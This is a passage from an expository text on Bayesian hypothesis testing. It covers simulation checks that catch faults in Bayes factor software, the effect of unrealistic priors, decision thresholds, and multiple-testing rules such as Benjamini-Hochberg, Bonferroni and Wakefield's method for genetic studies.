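The fuller method draws hypotheses and parameters from the reported posterior and compares them with the true ones that generated the data. If the posterior is correct, the true values should look like another draw. A good quantity to compare is the probability of the data under each set of values. In the yes-or-no example, the true hypothesis gives the observed answer a probability of 80% in four simulations out of five. A hypothesis drawn from a posterior that is always 50% does so only half the time. The true hypothesis therefore fits the data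 better on average than the draws do, which shows that the program has ignored information.

### Which checks caught which faults

Modrák and colleagues deliberately introduced faults to see which checks would detect them. In the yes-or-no example, they mixed up the hypotheses. They tested the next four faults in the table on sets of 25 counts, comparing a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial distribution that had the same mean but more variation. They tested the missing constant on a regression for grouped data about turtles. The last column gives the number of simulations in each test run, not the minimum needed to detect the fault.

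| Fault | Average posterior | Forecast test | SBC using the data | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses confused | Missed | Caught | Caught | 50 |
| All data ignored | Missed | Missed | Caught | 100 |
| Half the data ignored | Missed | Missed | Caught | 1,000 |
| Random errors in the Bayes factor | Mostly missed | Caught | Caught | 1,000 |
| Every Bayes factor multiplied by 7.4 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 200 |
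| Missing constant (a factor of 2) | Caught | Caught | Caught | 400 |

The average works best for finding errors that all go in the same direction. It detected the error of a factor of 7.4 in 88% of runs with ten simulations, but the error of a factor of 2 in only 47% of runs with 100 simulations.

Random errors in the Bayes factor can raise the FDR substantially while barely changing the average posterior probability. Modrák and colleagues added random errors to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, with a standard deviation of 2. In the normal-mean example, errors of that size would move the average posterior probability only from 50% to about 53%. But at a threshold of 3.67, they would raise the FDR from 1.9% to 16%, with a TDR of 54%. With the harsher utilities and even prior odds, expected utility would fall from 3.07 to about −0.5, so the researcher would do better never to declare a discovery.

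If the software ignores 20 of the 40 measurements, the Bayes factor is still correct for the 20 it uses, so R/O is still the right threshold. But the researcher finds fewer real effects, with the TDR falling from 48% to 35%.

Modrák and colleagues recommend at least several hundred simulations, and thousands when high precision matters. They combine the forecast test with SBC and use the average only as a supplement. For the existing software that passed their checks, they ran 2,000 simulations for each of two bridge sampling tests, 10,000 for a model with differences between groups and 50,000 for a t-test. They consider this software safe for standard models when little depends on the result.

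A check can fail even when the software is correct. The most common cause Modrák and colleagues found was a mismatch between the simulated data and the model. One package uses improper priors for the average and the noise, and nobody can simulate from these because they do not add up to a total probability of one. When Modrák and colleagues used fixed values instead, every check reported a fault that did not exist. They solved this by fitting the models to a small data set and using the resulting posterior as the prior for the simulations. Good's check can miss this kind of mismatch, as it did in both examples in the paper by Sekulovski and colleagues.

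### A prior that expects effects to be too large

Even a correctly computed Bayes factor is misleading if its prior is unrealistic. In the normal-mean example with 40 measurements, the researcher's prior has g = 10. Suppose real effects follow a prior with g = 1, so they are typically about a third as large as the researcher expects. The correct Bayes factor is then exp(z²/4) / √2.

| z-score | Reported Bayes factor (g = 10) | Correct Bayes factor (g = 1) |
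|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 2.04 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.34 | 3.67 | 2.8 |
| 2.57 | 6.0 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 434 | 39 |

The reported Bayes factor exaggerates the evidence in both directions. The researcher's prior predicts large z-scores more often than real effects produce them, so a large z-score seems stronger support for H1 than it is. The prior also predicts too few small z-scores, so a z-score near zero seems stronger evidence against an effect than it is.

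The next table shows the consequences for decisions, again with the harsher utilities and even prior odds.

| Real effects | Threshold for the reported Bayes factor | FDR | TDR | Probability that a claim is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected (g = 10) | 3.67 | 1.9% | 48% | 3.8% | 3.07 |
| Smaller (g = 1) | 3.67 | 1.9% | 10% | 16% | 0.21 |
| Smaller (g = 1) | 6.0 | 1.0% | 7% | 13% | 0.24 |

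The FDR does not depend on the size of real effects, so it stays at 1.9% when the threshold is unchanged. But the TDR falls from 48% to 10%, and the share of claims that are false rises from 3.8% to 16%. The best threshold for the reported Bayes factor is 6.0, which corresponds to a correct Bayes factor of 3.67.

A simulation can find this new threshold only if it generates realistic effects. If effects were simulated with a g of 1 and analysed with a g of 10, the average probability of H1 would be about 37%, which would reveal the mismatch. Earlier studies or a meta-analysis can supply realistic effects if they do not exaggerate the effects they report.

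### The same data under different priors

The reading-time experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on the prior. The Bayes factor was about 6.5 with the prior from the meta-analysis, but Schad and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive with every prior centred on zero. The normal approximation shows how the result changes with the width of the prior:

| Prior for the effect | One standard deviation in milliseconds | Bayes factor |
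|---|---|---|
| From the meta-analysis | 7 | 6.4 |
| Centred on zero, SD 0.005 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Centred on zero, SD 0.03 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Centred on zero, SD 0.1 | 81 | 1.2 |
| Centred on zero, SD 0.4 | 331 | 0.3 |

With a very narrow prior, H1 predicts almost the same data as H0, so the Bayes factor stays near 1. A very wide prior puts much of its probability on effects of hundreds of milliseconds, which the data rule out.

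Part of the gap between 2.2 and 6.4 arises because a prior centred on zero gives half its probability to effects in the wrong direction. Theory predicts faster reading after a plural noun, so a researcher could reasonably exclude slower reading from the prior. With a standard deviation of 0.03, this raises the Bayes factor from 2.2 to 4.3, which is enough to declare a discovery with the harsher utilities and prior odds of 1.

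The remaining increase depends on the meta-analysis predicting the size of the effect. Under the normal approximation, the largest Bayes factor any prior could give these data is 7.4, and only if H1 predicted the observed estimate exactly. The meta-analysis prior comes close to this maximum, partly because the meta-analysis included the same data. A researcher should therefore treat 6.4 as a generous figure and report how the decision changes under other reasonable priors. Choosing a prior because its Bayes factor passes the threshold would make false discoveries more common.

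The priors for parameters that both hypotheses share, such as the average response or the noise, also matter, but researchers tend to think about them less carefully than about the prior for the effect. Modrák and colleagues found that simulating from the wrong prior for these shared parameters could noticeably distort the checks, and they suspect that such priors can influence the Bayes factor considerably.

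### When neither hypothesis is true

A Bayes factor can strongly favour a false hypothesis, because it only compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Suppose H0 fixes a mean at 0, H1 fixes it at 1 and the true mean is 0.6. With 100 measurements, a standard deviation of 1 and a sample mean of 0.6, the Bayes factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 in favour of H1. At even prior odds, the reported probability of H1 is 99.995%, although the mean is not 1.

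Here there is an effect, but the mean is not 1. If the claim is "there is an effect", the Bayes factor has led to the right decision, but if the claim is "the mean is 1", declaring a discovery is a mistake. The researcher has to decide which claim the utilities refer to.

The problem is worse if both hypotheses share a false assumption. Suppose the 40 measurements in the normal-mean example are 20 measurements recorded twice, but both models treat them as independent. The z-score then varies more than either model predicts. At a threshold of 3.67, the FDR rises from 1.9% to 9.7%, and 16% of claims are false at even prior odds.

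Simulations from the two models cannot reveal this, because they also generate independent measurements. The researcher has to compare the models with real data. Schad and colleagues did this for the reading times by simulating new data from the fitted model. The simulated data matched the average reading time and the difference between conditions, but reading times varied more in the real experiment. Schad and colleagues were satisfied with the overall fit, but the mismatch is a reason to try a model that allows for more variation and see whether the Bayes factor changes.

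### What adjusting the threshold can repair

Schad and colleagues suggest that choosing the threshold by simulation may make up for a limited design, and the duplicated measurements are a good test of this. A simulation that includes the duplication gives a threshold of about 36 instead of 3.67. With the harsher utilities and even prior odds, using the higher threshold raises expected utility from 1.06 to 2.02.

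That equals the expected utility of a correct analysis of 20 independent measurements, whereas 40 would give 3.07. The new threshold corrects for the exaggerated evidence but doesn't add the information that another 20 independent measurements would provide.

The same limit applies when real effects are smaller than expected. Raising the threshold from 3.67 to 6.0 increased expected utility only from 0.21 to 0.24. With a correct prior, taking 400 measurements instead of 40 would raise expected utility to 3.07, before subtracting the effort of collecting them.

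Adjusting the threshold works fully in these examples because the correct Bayes factor always rises with the reported one, so a new threshold can select the same data sets as a correct analysis. This fails if the analysis ranks data sets wrongly. For instance, if a researcher's prior allows only positive effects, a data set with strong evidence for a negative effect gets a low Bayes factor, and no threshold will separate it from the data sets without an effect.

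Modrák and colleagues also warn against using simulation results to correct posterior probabilities, because a correction that is right on average may be wrong for particular data. In one of their t-test simulations, the noise level was fixed but the model treated it as unknown. The probabilities looked accurate overall, but the probability of H1 was too low in data sets with a large standard deviation and too high in those with a small one. A correction based on the overall results would have changed nothing. A researcher who finds a fault should therefore look for its cause and correct the model or the code, and adjust the threshold only if that is impossible.

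## Testing many hypotheses at once

A genetic study may test hundreds of thousands of variants (places in the genome where people's DNA differs) for a link to one disease. Nearly all of them have no link, so even a low false discovery rate (FDR) would produce many false claims. The threshold R/O accounts for this through the prior odds, provided that the total utility is the sum of the utilities of the separate decisions.

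### One threshold for every test

If a study's total utility is the sum of the utilities of its decisions, then its expected utility is the sum of their expected utilities, and each decision affects only its own term. The researcher therefore maximises the expected total by applying the threshold R/O to each test separately. This holds even when the results of different tests are correlated, as long as each posterior probability accounts for all the relevant data. Wakefield (2007), in *A Bayesian Measure of the Probability of False Discovery*, uses this rule for genetic studies.

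The number of tests affects the threshold only if it changes the prior odds. Suppose a geneticist tests 10,000 variants and expects 100 real effects, so that O is 1/99. Adding 90,000 equally promising variants leaves the threshold unchanged, and the geneticist can expect ten times as many discoveries, both true and false. But if the geneticist still expects only 100 real effects among the 100,000 variants, O falls to 1/999 and the threshold rises about tenfold. A CBMS (2012) lecture describes the extreme case, in which exactly one of m hypotheses is true and each has a prior probability of 1/m.

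The Bonferroni correction instead divides the significance level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of making even one false discovery. Jiang, Barmada and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Method for Evaluating and Discovering Disease Loci Associations*, point out that two studies with identical data on a variant could then reach opposite conclusions about it because one tested more variants. Testing pairs of variants makes this problem worse, since 500,000 variants form about 125 billion pairs. With a threshold of R/O, the pairs would have their own, much lower prior odds, and the threshold for single variants would stay the same.

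### An example with 10,000 tests

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 tests have a real effect and that each test is the normal-mean example with 40 measurements and g = 10. With the harsher utilities, R is 3.67 and the threshold is 3.67 × 99, or 363. A z-score must be at least 3.95 in size to pass. The FDR is 0.0078% and the true discovery rate (TDR) is 23%, so the expected numbers are:

false discoveries: 9,900 × 0.000078 ≈ 0.8

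true discoveries: 100 × 0.23 ≈ 23

The table compares this threshold with four others. The last column gives the expected total utility relative to making no claims at all.

| Rule | Threshold | False discoveries | True discoveries | Share of claims that are false | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold at even prior odds | 3.67 | 189 | 48 | 80% | −9,700 |
| Conventional threshold | 10 | 55 | 40 | 58% | −2,400 |
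| 5% of claims false | 231 | 1.3 | 25 | 5% | 302 |
| R/O | 363 | 0.8 | 23 | 3% | 308 |
| Bonferroni correction at 5% | 3,900 | 0.05 | 17 | 0.3% | 250 |

A threshold of 10 finds 17 more real effects than a threshold of 363 but adds 54 false discoveries, so the researcher would do better to claim nothing than to use it. The Bonferroni correction is too strict, giving up six or seven real effects to avoid less than one false discovery.

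### Limiting the share of false claims

Benjamini and Hochberg aim instead to keep the expected share of false claims (their "false discovery rate") below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × i/m, where i is its rank. The researcher then declares a discovery for that result and every result ranked before it. In the example, the procedure would typically stop near the 26th result, at a p-value of about 0.00013.

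A Bayesian version sorts the results by the posterior probability of H0. The sum of these probabilities over the claims is the expected number of false claims, so their average is the expected share of claims that are false. Suppose the five strongest results have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 6%, 11% and 30%. The average is 5% for the first four and 10% for all five, so a 5% limit on the expected share allows four claims. A 5% limit on each claim's probability of being false allows only two.

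*A Bayesian model selection approach for identifying differentially expressed transcripts* describes both rules for gene activity data. The rule that sets a limit on each claim kept the share of false claims well below the target but sometimes missed many real effects. *Bayesian Integrative Detection of Structural Variations With False Discovery Rate Control*, a recent application to large DNA rearrangements, uses the average to choose its cut-off.

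Maximising expected utility sets a limit on each claim, 1/(1 + R). Bickel (2002), in *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing*, shows how much the choice between the two limits can matter. If a true discovery is worth 1 and a false one −R, both relative to making no claim, the expected total is:

expected number of claims × [1 − (1 + R) × share of claims that are false]

Bickel calls this share the decisive false discovery rate and defines it as the expected number of false claims divided by the expected number of claims. John Storey had posed the same problem in terms of false discoveries and missed effects. Bickel shows that both versions have the same best cut-off.

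Bickel applied the formula to the activity of 7,129 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia. He set R at 19, so each discovery needed at least a 95% probability of being true. The best cut-off gave 910 discoveries, of which an estimated 1.25% were false, and a total utility of 683. Allowing 5% of discoveries to be false gave 1,496 discoveries but a total utility of only 1.4, because the 586 extra discoveries included about 63 false ones, which cancelled almost all of the benefit.

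This follows from the formula, because the expected total is zero when the share equals 1/(1 + R), the same as for making no claims. Xiang and colleagues also point this out.

### The utility ratio behind a chosen share

If all the tests have the same design and prior odds, both rules rank the results in the same order and accept them from the top, differing only in where they stop. Every chosen share then corresponds to some value of R. *Optimal test statistic under normality assumption* (2023) presents this correspondence as a theorem. In the example, a share of 5% requires a threshold of 231, so R is 231/99, or 2.3. The next table gives R for other shares and for a larger study, with 1% of effects real in both studies.

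| Chosen share of false claims | R with 40 measurements per test | R with 400 measurements per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.12 |

A researcher who always allows 5% of claims to be false is therefore acting as if false discoveries mattered less in larger studies. With 400 measurements, most of the discoveries are almost certainly true, so the rule also accepts very weak ones, the weakest of which have a 66% chance of being false. With the harsher utilities, the 5% rule has an expected total of 876 in this study, compared with 1,003 for R/O.

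A list with a 5% share of false claims has 19 true claims for each false one, but the best threshold for an R of 19 can give a much smaller share. In the example with 40 measurements, it would make only 0.6% of the claims false. *A comparison of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with some Bayesian rules* (2008) pairs a share of α with losses of 1 − α for a false discovery and α for a miss, which gives an R of 19 when α is 5%. This pairing guarantees only that the list is no worse than making no claims.

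Fixing the share of claims that are false can still be the right aim if, for example, a journal's reputation depends on the percentage of its claims that hold up. The share then belongs in the utility function. *FDR and Bayesian Multiple Comparisons Rules* (Muller, Parmigiani and Rice, 2006) derives the best rule for one loss function that controls this share, and the rule is a variation of the Benjamini and Hochberg procedure. *Optimal Sample Size for Multiple Testing* (Muller, Parmigiani and colleagues, 2004) uses the same loss function to choose both which claims to make and how large the study should be.

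Other researchers may care about the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that are false. *Spatially-Dependent Multiple Testing Under Model Misspecification* (2017), which studies human influence on extreme weather, compares a 20% limit on that share with a limit of 20 false discoveries in total. The two limits are the same for a list of 100 claims, but for a list of 1,000, a limit of 20 allows only 2% of the claims to be false.

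### Wakefield's method for genetic studies

Calculating an exact Bayes factor for every variant would take much computation. Wakefield uses an approximation that needs only the estimated effect, on a log scale, and its standard error. It is the formula from the normal-mean example, with g equal to the prior variance of the effect divided by the squared standard error. (Wakefield puts H0 in the numerator, so his Bayes factors are the reciprocals of the ones here.) Readers can apply the approximation to any published estimate with a confidence interval.

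Wakefield reports a variant if the posterior odds of H0 are below the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false discovery. That ratio is 1/R, so this is equivalent to a Bayes factor threshold of R/O. His example is a study of 131 variants in 2,250 people with lung cancer and 2,899 without it. He expected two or three real effects and gave each variant a prior probability of 2%, which makes O equal to 1/49. He considered a miss three times as bad as a false discovery, so R is 1/3 and the threshold is 49/3, or 16.3. The prior for H1 gave a 95% probability to relative risks between 2/3 and 3/2.

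| Variant | Relative risk | p-value | BF10 | Probability that a claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.0016 | 25 | 67% |
| B | 0.71 | 0.0031 | 14 | 78% |
| D | 0.20 | 0.000014 | 8 | 86% |

Only variant A passes, although a claim about it is more likely to be false than true. Making the claim is still reasonable if it only means that A deserves further study. If R were 3.67, the threshold would be 180 and no variant would pass.

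A method that limits the share of false claims to 5% also selects one variant, but it selects D, which has by far the smallest p-value. D is rare, so its estimate is imprecise, and a relative risk of 0.20 is very surprising under Wakefield's prior for H1 as well as under H0. If the prior allowed relative risks between 1/3 and 3, the Bayes factor for D would be about 390. The two methods disagree here because of the prior on effect size, and a geneticist who expects rare variants to have large effects should choose a wider prior for them.

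The right value of R also depends on what happens to the claims. In *Reporting and interpretation in genome-wide association studies*, Wakefield (2008) simulated 317,000 variants, 100 with real effects, in 3,000 patients and 3,000 controls.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false discovery | Threshold | True discoveries | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 792 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 158 | 8 | 55 |
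| 50 | 63 | 12 | 164 |
| 100 | 32 | 18 | 370 |

The longest list might suit a first stage with a cheap follow-up, although it still omits 82 of the 100 real effects. Wakefield recommends a stricter ratio for the final stage.

He also shows how to combine evidence from two stages of a study, using a genetic variant linked to type 2 diabetes. The Bayes factor was about 19 million in the first stage and about 525 in the second. With a prior probability of 1 in 50,000 that the variant has an effect, the second stage alone would give a 99% probability of no effect. The combined Bayes factor was about 6 × 10¹³. This is several thousand times the product of the two separate Bayes factors, because the second estimate was close to the value expected from the first stage.

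### Estimating the prior odds from the tests

With a large set of tests, we can estimate the prior odds from the p-values. When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so about half of the p-values from such tests exceed 0.5. Real effects rarely produce p-values that large, so doubling the number above 0.5 gives a rough estimate of how many tests have no effect. Storey developed methods of this kind.

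This works well when real effects are common. In the leukaemia data, Bickel estimated that 59% of the genes did not differ between the two types of patient. Assuming instead that almost no genes differed would have reduced discoveries from 910 to 768, but the estimated total utility only from 683 to 656.

When real effects are rare, the estimate of their proportion can be useless. In the example with 10,000 tests, its standard error is about one percentage point, as large as the true proportion, 1%. In Wakefield's simulation, the estimate was 0.3%, ten times the true proportion of 0.03%. A researcher who overestimated the proportion tenfold in the example would use a threshold of 33 instead of 363. That threshold would give 33 true discoveries, 13 false ones and an expected total utility of −214. For rare effects, earlier studies are a better source of prior odds.

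The tests can also show how large the real effects are. The probability that a result with a given z-score is false equals the expected number of such results from tests without an effect, divided by the expected number from all tests. But few results fall near the threshold, so their frequency there is hard to estimate. In the example, only one or two z-scores would be between 3.9 and 4.0 in size. Bickel (2003), in *Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression*, avoids this estimate by choosing the cut-off with the highest estimated total utility, which requires only the number of results beyond each cut-off. In simulations with 1,000 real effects among 5,000 tests, this gave a lower average loss than estimating the frequency at each point.

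Prior odds can differ between tests. *The functional false discovery rate with applications to genomics* lets them depend on other information about each test. Suppose a geneticist can identify a group of 1,000 variants, out of the 10,000, that contains 55 of the 100 real effects. The Bayes factor threshold becomes 63 for these variants and 730 for the rest. The expected number of true discoveries rises from 23 to 26, with an expected 0.9 false discoveries, and total utility rises from 308 to 343.

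### When utilities do not add up

The total utility can be a sum over tests even when utilities differ between tests. *Capturing the Severity of Type II Errors in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing* (2014), for example, treats missing a larger effect as a worse error. The researcher can still decide about each test separately, using the expected severity of a miss given the data, unless the value of one claim depends on the others.

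If a single false claim would discredit the whole list, true discoveries count only when the list contains no false ones. In the example, a threshold of 363 gives 23 true discoveries on average but only a 46% chance of no false ones, so the expected number of true discoveries that count is about 11. The best threshold is about 1,850, which gives 19 true discoveries on average and an 89% chance of no false ones, raising the expected number that count to about 17.

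Each doubtful claim now puts the rest of the list at risk, so R equals the expected number of true discoveries on the list, here about 19. The best threshold therefore depends on the number of tests, even if the prior odds stay the same. With 20,000 tests and 200 real effects, it would be about 3,400.

The Bonferroni correction comes close to the best rule in this case, with 16 true discoveries that keep their value. *Power-enhanced multiple decision functions controlling family-wise error and false discovery rates* (2009) defines a loss that is 1 if there is any false discovery and 0 otherwise, and the correction limits the expected value of this loss. Wakefield considers the correction justified when a researcher thinks it possible that none of the effects are real, but too conservative for the early stages of a genetic study.

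*Non-marginal Decisions* (2013) discusses a stricter loss, which treats the whole set of decisions as a failure unless every one is right. If the tests are independent, the researcher should choose the more probable hypothesis in each. But suppose that exactly one of three genes causes a disease, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Each gene is probably not the cause, so deciding about them separately would rule out all three, which is certain to be wrong. Naming the first gene and ruling out the other two has a 40% chance of being right, the highest of any combination.
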